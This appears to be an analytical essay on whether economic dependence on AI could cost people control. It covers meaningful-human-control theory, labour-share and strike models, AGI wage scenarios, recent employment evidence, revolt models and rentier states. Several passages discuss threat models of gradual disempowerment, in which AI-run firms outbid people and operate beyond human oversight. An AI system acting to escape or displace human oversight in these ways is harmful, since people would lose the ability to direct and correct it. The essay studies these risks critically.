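Other researchers study how people can control machines that act without step-by-step instructions. This work began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own after launch. Many governments agreed that such weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

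Tracking means that the system responds to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. The idea is adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have believed it had it been false. Someone who mistakes a recording of last year's tennis final for this year's may correctly believe that Federer has won this year, but he does not know it, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

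Machines can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs and also classified new ones correctly. It was tracking the wrong property, the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf, but nobody could have discovered the problem from its answers alone.

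Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. In that case, no one meets the condition, and the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

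The two conditions could plausibly be extended to an economy, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already apply them to more than the machine itself. They suggest a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if cyclists had separate lanes, and they count laws, training and institutions as part of the design. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, look for a balance between humans and AI-based systems "within our global society and environment".

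Tracking applies fairly well to an economy, provided one specifies whose reasons the economy tracks. A market responds quickly to what people with money want, but poorly to a sick person who cannot pay for medicine, however strong her moral claim, unless the state or a charity gives her the means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system has to track, and accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad ends. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control. By the same reasoning, an economy that tracked only the wishes of a few shareholders would be under human control, though not under popular control.

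The tracing condition is harder to extend. Suppose rents double in a city because thousands of landlords use software that raises them a little whenever a flat nearby lets quickly. Each landlord may understand her software and accept responsibility for her own rents, but nobody understands the combined effect or takes responsibility for it. The same can happen when landlords set their rents by hand, so market economies already fail this condition for many of their most important results.

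But the condition may still hold one level up, for a parliament. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that a pilot, who cannot check every component of a plane, has a duty to check beforehand that its systems will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency. Similarly, a parliament doesn't need to understand how each rent came about, but somebody in it should know whether it could cap rents and should accept responsibility for the decision. A parliament that let every firm automate without asking whether it could still intervene would be neglecting a similar duty.

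### Nobody controls a market economy now

One objection is that the question wrongly assumes people had control to lose, since nobody has ever controlled a market economy.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic description of how a market economy works without a controller. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagines that tin has become scarce, because either a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. No planner could have arranged this, because the necessary knowledge of local circumstances is scattered among millions of people. Hayek later called such an arrangement a spontaneous order, meaning that it results from what people do but has no designer and no overall purpose.

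If he is right, nobody controls the economy as a whole. A baker decides how much bread to bake and a customer decides what to buy, but nobody decides how much bread a country eats. Automation would change who does the baking, but still nobody would decide the total. AI-run firms in the example country respond to prices, as firms run by people did. An objector could add that governments that tried to direct whole economies mostly did badly, so people would be foolish to want the control they are said to be losing.

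In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) raises a similar doubt, but more pessimistically. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he suggests asking "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?" He is asking whether the requirements of an advanced technological society determine how it operates, regardless of the character of the people who supposedly hold power. He also describes "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to fit the available technical means. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, discussing Winner, points out that people argue about whether to accept each new technology but take for granted that they live with cars, power plants, packaged meat and antibiotics. If technology already restricts people's choices this much, AI would only continue an existing condition.

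Hayek's point holds for particular results, such as the price of tin, but the objection works only if it holds for everything. The police officer at the crossroads controls the traffic without knowing or choosing where any of the drivers are going. Similarly, a legislature that bans child labour or taxes petrol changes what happens throughout the economy without deciding what anyone produces. Hayek himself thought that markets needed a framework of general laws. Kulveit and colleagues observe that markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions and have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant. Governments have since outlawed a number of these. This control is far from complete, since human trafficking survives as a large illegal industry, but it is clearly something people could lose.

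Winner's version is harder to answer because it concerns how difficult it is to change course. A parliament could lawfully ban cars, but voters have chosen their homes, jobs and schools on the assumption that they can drive, and a ban would disrupt their lives more than they would accept. By the standard of the heating system, then, they have little control over whether their society depends on cars. They have some control over how it depends on them, since they can set speed limits, require cleaner engines and build railways. Popular control today is therefore uneven, and weakest over the technologies on which daily life already depends. This is a reason not to overstate any loss of control to AI, but people could still lose a lot if AI made the rest of the economy as hard to change as the use of cars.

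Reverse adaptation also exposes a weakness in Pettit's account. Pettit counts a direction as acceptable if people are in fact disposed to accept it, whether or not they ought to. Ingham agrees, since control should be sensitive to people's actual attitudes. But if living with a system gradually teaches people to want what it provides, they will accept its direction, and their agreement will look like control. People may be equally satisfied whether they control the system or have adapted to it, so a better test is whether its direction would change if they came to want something else.

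### Control or fortunate alignment

Another reply to Hayek's objection is that an economy nobody directs can still serve people because it runs on their work and spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and say that payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century (a different series from the official one, which fell to 53% in 2026). They add that even societies that committed atrocities relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

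The reply explains how people who never directed the economy could still lose something valuable, but it is doubtful that what they would lose is control. Firms respond to spending, which has matched people's needs reasonably well because most people, or someone in their household, earned a wage. Spending is only a proxy for need, however, and markets have always overlooked people with urgent needs and no money. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, firms would respond to spending as accurately as before, but most people's needs would no longer affect what firms produce.

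On the other hand, a customer who changes bakeries because the bread is stale corrects the baker, and she doesn't depend on his goodwill, since he needs her money. Many such decisions together impose a pattern on production. In that respect, spending and work meet Pettit's second condition better than many political rights do. But customers' influence is very unequal, since a rich customer counts for more than a poor one. Customers also never choose a direction together. Each chooses only her own bread, and the town's last small bakery may close as a result, even though most of them would have voted to keep it.

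For the most part, then, this is alignment without popular control. The alignment had stable causes, and it protected people when their governments failed them. Losing it would remove a safeguard for popular control, but would not itself be a loss of control.

In the example country, firms still compete to sell residents bread and still notice when they stop buying it, but the money residents spend now comes from a payment that parliament can cut. Before automation, even an employer who cared nothing for the public had to pay wages. Now the link between people's needs and what firms produce depends on a political decision. If citizens really control their parliament, they can maintain that link, and might even serve the poorest people better than the labour market did. If they don't, employers' need for workers no longer protects them.

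### Four questions about any claimed loss

A claim that people have lost control to AI is easier to assess if the person making it answers four questions. One such claim is that the people of the example country lost control of their food supply when firms automated the farms.

1. Who held control before? Farmers decided what to plant and supermarket buyers decided what to stock. Most citizens did neither. If AI systems and their operators now make these decisions, the farmers and buyers have lost control of them, and the public as a body has lost only whatever it exercised through its government.
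2. Over what? The public never set the price of bread or the number of bakeries, so it cannot have lost control of them. It did set rules on pesticides, labelling and animal welfare, and it is these that the claim has to be about.
3. To what degree? Control over a rule can weaken while the rule stays on the books. If parliament used to ban a pesticide and see farms comply by the next season, one can check whether a ban still has that effect, how long it takes, and whether inspectors would notice if firms ignored it. It also matters whether everyone's share of influence has shrunk or only some people's. A minority that was always outvoted may have had very little to lose.
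4. What would it cost to regain? If the pesticide rules have lapsed because nobody enforced them, hiring inspectors might be enough. If citizens wanted people to run the farms again, they would need years to train them, and they would have to keep the automated farms going in the meantime or go hungry. The answer also depends on who can pay. A cost that the owners of the farms could easily meet may be far beyond citizens whose only income is the public payment.

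## How workers and consumers lose bargaining power

The argument that economic dependence on AI amounts to a loss of human control starts with work. When AI can do what employees do, firms need fewer of them, and the labour share (the part of national income paid for human work) falls. Strikes disrupt the economy less because strikers produce less of its output. Households that lived on wages also have less to spend, so they have less influence over what firms produce.

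Earlier machines did not weaken workers' bargaining power, at least not for long. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which calculation to do. If an AI system can also choose the calculation, that person is no longer needed.

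Firms have reasons to replace workers with AI even where it does the job no better. They can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while each new accountant takes years to train. They also have to pay an accountant a minimum wage and social security contributions, which software doesn't require. Students' expectations can speed up the change. A student who thinks software will soon translate every contract won't spend years learning legal translation, and once few people have learned it, firms have little choice but to use the software.

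### A model of a general strike

A simple model shows how pay and bargaining power can move in opposite directions. Output *Y* depends on the number of machines *K*, including AI, and the amount of human work *L*:

Y = (0.4·K^0.5 + 0.6·L^0.5)^2

The power 0.5 means a square root. The numbers are illustrative. The workforce stays at *L* = 1, everyone has a job, and only the number of machines changes. Firms compete for workers, so the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from a little more work.

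With 100 machines, the square root of *K* is 10, so output is (4 + 0.6)², or about 21. If everybody stops working, the machines alone produce 4², or 16. A general strike therefore reduces output by about 24%.

| Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost in a general strike | Owners' income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| 100 | 21 | 2.8 | 13% | 24% | 13% |
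| 10,000 | 1,648 | 24 | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% |

The wage rises fortyfold because each worker has more machines to work with. Over the same range, a general strike goes from crippling the country to costing about as much as a recession. Workers' income can therefore rise while they lose almost all their bargaining power, and anyone who looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that their position had strengthened.

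The machines' owners stop paying wages during a strike, so their income falls by a smaller percentage than the country's output. They lose 60% of their income if there is one machine and 1.5% if there are 10,000, while the strikers lose their whole wage in both cases.

Workers can still bargain over their own pay, but not over anything that matters much to the economy as a whole. With 10,000 machines, a strike costs the owners about 24 units of income, almost as much as they pay in wages. Owners facing a permanent strike would do better to nearly double everyone's pay, but they would not concede more than that. If the workers demanded that firms close some of their data centres, at a cost of 5% of the owners' income, the owners would accept the strike instead. With one machine, they would have given in.

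An individual worker in this model is not economically dependent either. She can leave one employer for another at the same high wage, so she needs no particular firm's goodwill. She has lost a power that she had only together with other workers. Residents of the example country are worse off in this respect. Human work earns 3% of national income there, so in the model a general strike would reduce output by about 6%. Most residents also have no job to walk out of.

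### What consumers can withdraw

If workers own no machines and spend everything they earn, their share of total spending equals the labour share, which falls from 60% to 1.5% in the model. They buy forty times as much as before, but nearly all the spending that firms compete for now comes from others.

Consumers lose influence as more of the economy consists of firms that supply one another and the owners. A boycott by workers would still bankrupt a bakery chain that sells only to them, however small a part of the economy bread had become. But households can't boycott a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres, because they never bought from it. They could boycott its customers, or its customers' customers, but only if they could identify those firms and the firms sold to households.

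Redistribution can restore people's influence as consumers, but not the leverage they once had from striking. If the parliament of the example country paid residents half of national income, those residents might account for about half of all spending, and firms would have good reason to make what they wanted. The payments would let residents afford to strike for years, but striking would give them no leverage because nobody would need their work. Their influence as consumers would last only as long as parliament kept paying them, which depends on taxes and votes.

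### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In the model's last row, workers are rich but have little influence, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They think most economic activity could eventually serve AI operations, such as building huge computing facilities to run calculations that no human understands, for purposes that don't matter to people. They would count this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends.

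A falling labour share does not by itself mean that the economy stops serving people. In the model, somebody owns the machines and receives the other 98.5% of income. If the owners are people who decide how to spend it, the economy still serves the wishes of a very small group. For it to serve nobody, the owners would also have to stop deciding. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because AI-run business would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee.

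Kulveit and colleagues think people could fall into absolute disempowerment, struggling to meet even basic needs, if AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The model can be extended to show how workers could be outbid for land. If workers and owners each spend a tenth of their income on land, and the supply of land is fixed, the price of land rises with total income, by a factor of about 1,650. Wages, measured in ordinary goods, rise only by a factor of 40, so the share of land that workers can buy falls from 60% to 1.5%.

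Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because other customers pay better. Entertainment could become almost free while food becomes hard to afford. In another of their scenarios, financial markets move too fast for people to take part in or regulate, and people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

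Competition for land is the most concrete of these mechanisms, since it requires only a fixed supply and richer bidders. A government could prevent its worst effects by reserving land for housing or by raising the public payment along with rents. The example country's residents have so far avoided absolute disempowerment only because parliament has kept the payment high enough.

### When wages collapse

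The model makes the strong assumptions that machines and people can fairly easily substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 2) and that machines can produce something with no people at all. If the elasticity were 1, the labour share would stay at 60% and a general strike would stop production completely, however many machines there were. It also assumes that firms can instantly rearrange production around the missing workers, so it understates the damage in the first days of a real strike.

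The model also assumes that firms get more machines but that the machines don't get better at replacing people. If they did, wages could fall. With 100 machines, raising the weight on machines from 0.4 to 0.95 and lowering the weight on labor from 0.6 to 0.05 increases output from 21 to 91 and cuts the wage from 2.8 to about 0.5.

Korinek and Suh study this kind of change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, all work is divided into small tasks of different complexity. Machines can do any task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Unlike in the model above, the tasks are complements, so doing more of one hardly makes up for leaving another undone.

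A numerical example in their framework shows why wages can collapse. In it, there are 99 machines for every worker, machines and workers are equally good at any task both can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines can't do 5% of the tasks, human work is scarce and the wage is about 18.5 units. If that share falls to 0.5%, half the workforce is enough for those tasks, and the other half have to do the same tasks as machines for the same pay. Since employers can hire from either half, everyone's wage falls to 1, while output rises from 86 to 100.

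If half the workers in this economy strike, the rest take over the tasks that need people, and output drops by only 0.5%. Even if 99% strike, output falls by just a fifth. But if every worker strikes, production stops entirely, because nobody does the tasks that machines can't. Workers who earn 1% of national income could therefore still halt the economy, provided almost nobody broke the strike. Once machines can do those tasks too, workers lose this power. A complete strike then reduces output by 1%, and the owners lose nothing, because the strikers had been paid exactly what they added.

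The labour share is therefore an imperfect guide to workers' bargaining power. In the first model, workers are well paid but have hardly any, while in this one they are badly paid and have a great deal in principle, but could use it only if nearly all of them acted together.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period. There is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so people always have some left, and wages rise indefinitely.
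- In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity has an upper limit and machines can do everything within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- The aggressive AGI scenario is similar, except that full automation takes five years.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many harder tasks remain. Wages recover once firms have built up enough capital to make human work scarce again.

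*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the effect on wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation lowers wages by displacing workers, while more capital raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation is too fast, wages can fall even if some tasks are never automated.

As lydianottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is modelled on Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario. In their business-as-usual scenario, people keep their share of income, at least initially, so the collapse of that share depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think they might because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. That is a good argument that machines could eventually do everything, but it doesn't show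 when they will or whether it would be worth the cost.

### Economists' objections

Many economists would expect people to keep some valuable work even if machines did everything better, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which people are to AI as ants are to people. The AI might still trade with people, because resources it uses for one task aren't available for another.

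In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) accepts that people would keep earning wages but denies that this would keep them important. He supposes that AI can do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. A worker is then worth the computing power she saves, so her wage stays above zero but can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage does not require trading partners to specialise in different work, and that if one partner is large enough, it produces everything and sets the prices.

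Comparative advantage explains how both sides can gain from trade, but each side's bargaining power depends on what the other would lose if the trade stopped. A small island may gain enormously from trading with a continent that would lose very little without it. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage people can live on, particularly if machines compete with them for land and energy.

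A stronger objection is that some human work might be a bottleneck for the rest of the economy. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely without ever more of that work or an unlimited rise in its value. His likely examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests this may include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

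He argues that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, because it would be inefficient to let a fixed number of people limit the economy's growth. People may still do some supplementary work, but only because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Total output then becomes the sum of what computers and people each add, instead of depending on the two together, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

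Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together can currently perform about 10^21. Using the higher figure, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^27. Labour's share would fall below 1% once computers reached 10^30, a billion times the current figure. That is a very long way off, but Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54.

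Bottlenecks could still matter for a long time before then. Workers who do the last essential tasks that machines can't do might earn very high wages until a new system can replace them. They would also have a lot of leverage, but few other people would share it. If only 200 engineers could restart the example country's power grid after a failure, they could force concessions by refusing to do it, but the rest of the population would have no more influence than before.

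Restrepo is more optimistic about pay than Korinek and Suh. He argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, since a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, they would stay in the AI economy only if they earned at least as much there. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land, although he expects AI to expand the supply of many such resources.

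In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers might lose as it becomes fully automated. They also question his assumption that people would be paid what their work adds, because the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to set pay differently. This seriously weakens any reassurance from rising wages in these models, because competition between employers keeps those wages up. If the owners could end that competition, workers would have little leverage to defend their pay.

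Finally, people may insist on a human for some services. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose spectators value human struggle and achievement, which a machine cannot supply. Korinek and Suh show that wages could keep growing even after machines could do all the work, if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people. Restrepo replies that enough computing power might make up for the lack of a human. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless system that knew the patient perfectly and was as good as the world's best therapists.

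Some people probably would, and the objection may well be right about jobs and incomes, but it is weaker when applied to bargaining power. If all the footballers in the example country went on strike, their fans would be miserable, but everyone would still have food and electricity. A strike by judges could paralyse the courts, because the law requires their signatures. But if a machine could do their work, judges would have this power only while the law reserved the job for humans, which depends on political support.

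### What has happened to work so far

The most detailed evidence of AI displacing workers concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from the company ADP to follow the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. It ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could affect, divided them into five groups, and compared each group's employment before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

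Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

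In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main regression, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused this gap. It halves to about 9 points when they account for how many workers in each occupation went to college, and it is no longer statistically significant with all their controls. This may mean that something else hurt young graduates, or that AI hurts them because they do the kind of work it can do. Some of the difference in trends also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

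Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms may prefer experienced staff. In separate analyses, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

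The timing gives their explanation some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that similarly finds lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

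But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point difference shrinks only to 15 points and remains significant. Brynjolfsson's team counts how many young people have jobs in each occupation, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure the share of new hires who are junior. The payroll data also run until mid-2026, by which time AI systems were considerably more capable. Remote work probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring, and AI may explain more of it now than it did in 2023.

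There is little sign of displacement across the workforce as a whole. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this agrees with US studies by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag. Lambert and Schindler report that Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. These results cannot rule out large effects later. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth.

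These studies all measure employment, hiring or pay. None measures control, or even measures bargaining power directly. A software company that stops hiring beginners may come to depend more on its experienced engineers, who could then win more by threatening to leave. A company could also keep all its staff while AI made them easy to replace, and employment figures wouldn't reflect their loss of bargaining power. Better evidence would be how much output firms lose when workers strike, and whether firms that use more AI can hold out longer.

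The labour share roughly indicates how far the process has gone. It was 53% in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, and at that level a general strike in the first model would still reduce output by 78%.

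## How governments stop depending on their citizens

Governments have needed people's work as much as employers have. They have also needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey most laws without being forced to. If AI-run firms pay the taxes and machines do the policing, people lose the leverage that came from being needed, and their votes might lose their effect too.

### What governments needed people for

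Kulveit and colleagues discuss three kinds of support that states get from citizens and could get from AI instead. The first is tax. A government funded by taxes on wages has an interest in healthy, educated and productive workers, but one funded by taxes on AI firms mainly needs the firms to do well. The second is security. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a ruler who treats people too harshly risks a revolt by his own forces, and individual officers may refuse an order. The third is law, which people write, interpret and enforce, often using their own judgement about how strictly to apply it.

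Governments would have strong reasons to automate all three. Rival states would be doing so, and machines might cost less than officials. Machines also wouldn't take bribes, build a following of their own or refuse orders. In the example country, this obedience keeps the machines under control, but it also removes a check on the people who give them orders.

Historians and political scientists disagree about which of these needs led governments to grant people the vote. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the literature and treats war as a major cause. Rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they gave political rights to the men who served, and people who paid higher taxes for a war asked for the vote in return. Most European countries that adopted universal suffrage did so around a major war. Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped, but von Knebel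 points out that schooling took decades to benefit employers and that any one factory owner gained little from it.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that industrial owners had less to lose from democracy than landowners did, and more to fear from resisting it. A government could easily divide landowners' estates among the voters. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from public schools if they need workers who can read. Meanwhile, industry brought people together in cities and armies, where they could organise a revolt more easily.

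Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters might demand far more redistribution, and the investors would gain nothing from an educated public. Automated policing would also make revolt less threatening. Garfinkel notes that states have existed for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so he would bet that it won't last, though he doubts that anyone can predict this with confidence. The long record is weak evidence by itself, because some social trends have died out after a few centuries while others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted well over a thousand years.

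### When a revolt is worth the risk

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have modelled how the threat of revolt can win people the vote. Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, sets out a simple version. A rich minority holds power and receives a share θ of national income, so everybody else lives on the remaining share, 1 − θ. If the others revolt, they always win and take everything that is left, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's income. They would then live on 1 − μ. A revolt makes them better off if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as

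θ > μ

For example, suppose the rich receive half of all income and the poor receive the other half. If a revolt would destroy 40% of the total, the poor could expect to end up with the remaining 60%, which is more than they have now. If it would destroy 60%, they would end up with only 40% and would do better not to revolt.

People can organise a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a recession. When they can, the rich have a reason to offer them money, but everyone knows the payments may stop once the danger has passed. If the danger rarely returns and a revolt would destroy little, even a generous offer is not worth accepting. In the model, the rich can then extend the vote instead. This makes the promise of redistribution credible, because a majority of voters can keep taxing the rich in quiet years.

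AI could make a revolt more attractive by increasing inequality. In the example country, θ is about 97% before taxes and public payments. If the payments stopped, a revolt would be worthwhile even if it destroyed 96% of the economy.

But the model assumes that revolts always succeed, and automated policing could make success very unlikely. Suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and that failed rebels are left with nothing. A revolt then raises people's expected income only if

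p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

| Owners' share of income | Income a revolt would destroy | Chance of success that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | Above 83% |
| 97% | 40% | Above 5% |
| 97% | 90% | Above 30% |
| 97% | 98% | None |

With very high inequality, people would gain on average even from a revolt that would probably fail. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government, which could bring the chance of success below 5%. Automation might also make a successful revolt more destructive. The rebels would win very little if they captured the data centres but couldn't operate them and nobody could run the farms by hand.

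Under the same formula, a revolt is not worthwhile if owners leave everyone else at least p(1 − μ) of income. If a revolt would destroy 40% of income, this share is 60% when success is certain, 30% at a 50% chance of success and 3% at a 5% chance. People in the example country already earn 3% from work, so the owners could then cancel the public payment without giving anyone a financial reason to revolt. Fear of revolt would no longer protect the payment, although elections still might.

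Nobody knows how far automation would lower the chance of success. Von Knebel mentions that autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state, which could raise that chance. The formula also treats people as if they cared only about average income, but most would not risk their lives for a 6% chance of being richer.

### Doubts about the revolt model

Even when people would gain from a revolt, each has a reason to let others do the fighting, because someone who stays at home runs no risk and still benefits from the new government's redistribution. *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?* (Apolte, 2010) criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for leaving out this problem and concentrating on inequality. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) avoids it by assuming that rebels receive private rewards for taking part. People would therefore benefit from a revolt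 when θ > μ, but that doesn't mean one will happen. This makes surveillance more important, because a government that can identify the first few organisers may never face a mass revolt.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. He cites evidence that countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. This evidence counts more against private guns as a check on government than against revolt in general, because crowds and strikes can make a country ungovernable without winning a battle. British Prime Minister Earl Grey reportedly said that the aim of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

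The example country is already a democracy, so its people need to keep power more than win it. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model covers this case too. When inequality is high, voters choose high taxes, and a coup may cost the rich less than paying them. Argentina, where universal male suffrage became effective in 1912, had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with democracy returning in between. On this account, the owners in the example country would have an unusually strong motive for a coup, because they receive nearly all the income that voters could redistribute.

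The historical record only partly supports this prediction. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found that conflict between elites and masses over distribution drove fewer than a third of the reversions from democracy they studied. Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, argue that democracy's survival depends on competition between economic elites rather than a struggle between a united elite and relatively poor voters. They link unequal land ownership to democratic collapse. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the owners of the AI firms have rivals with interests of their own. But in all these cases the rich still needed other people's work, so they may have lost more from coups than the rich in the example country would.

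### What oil states can show

The nearest comparison is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource and needs little tax from its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the comparison to AI. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people partly because it pays, and that if AI brings in the money instead, they will have much less reason to pay for schools, wages or a welfare state. They think the incentive to stop investing in people would be stronger than in oil states, because oil runs out and people have to extract it.

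In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He considered three explanations. Oil money might let governments keep taxes low and buy support, it might pay for stronger security forces, or it might produce growth without the social changes that usually help democracy.

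Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country may depend on oil for the same reasons it has a dictator. A weak state with few industries, for instance, may struggle with both democracy and economic growth. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and many of their estimates suggested the opposite.

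In their reply, *The Big Oil Change*, Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) argued that this long view hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Governments later nationalised the industry and kept far more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil became an obstacle to democratic transitions only after these changes.

If they are right, a resource that makes a country rich doesn't harm democracy unless the income reaches the government. In the example country, private owners receive the profits and the government gets a share through taxes. It no longer needs taxes from ordinary people but still needs them from the firms, so it is less independent than a ruler who owns an oil field. The dispute is also mainly about whether oil keeps dictatorships in place, not whether it would bring down an established democracy.

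Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its citizens still choose their government. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who stresses that Norway already had a stable democracy, capable officials and little corruption when it found oil.

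Norway is a good counterexample to the claim that resource income always corrupts a government. It is a weaker guide to the example country, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and Drago and Laine put oil at only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essays also objected that Norway differs from a country such as Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

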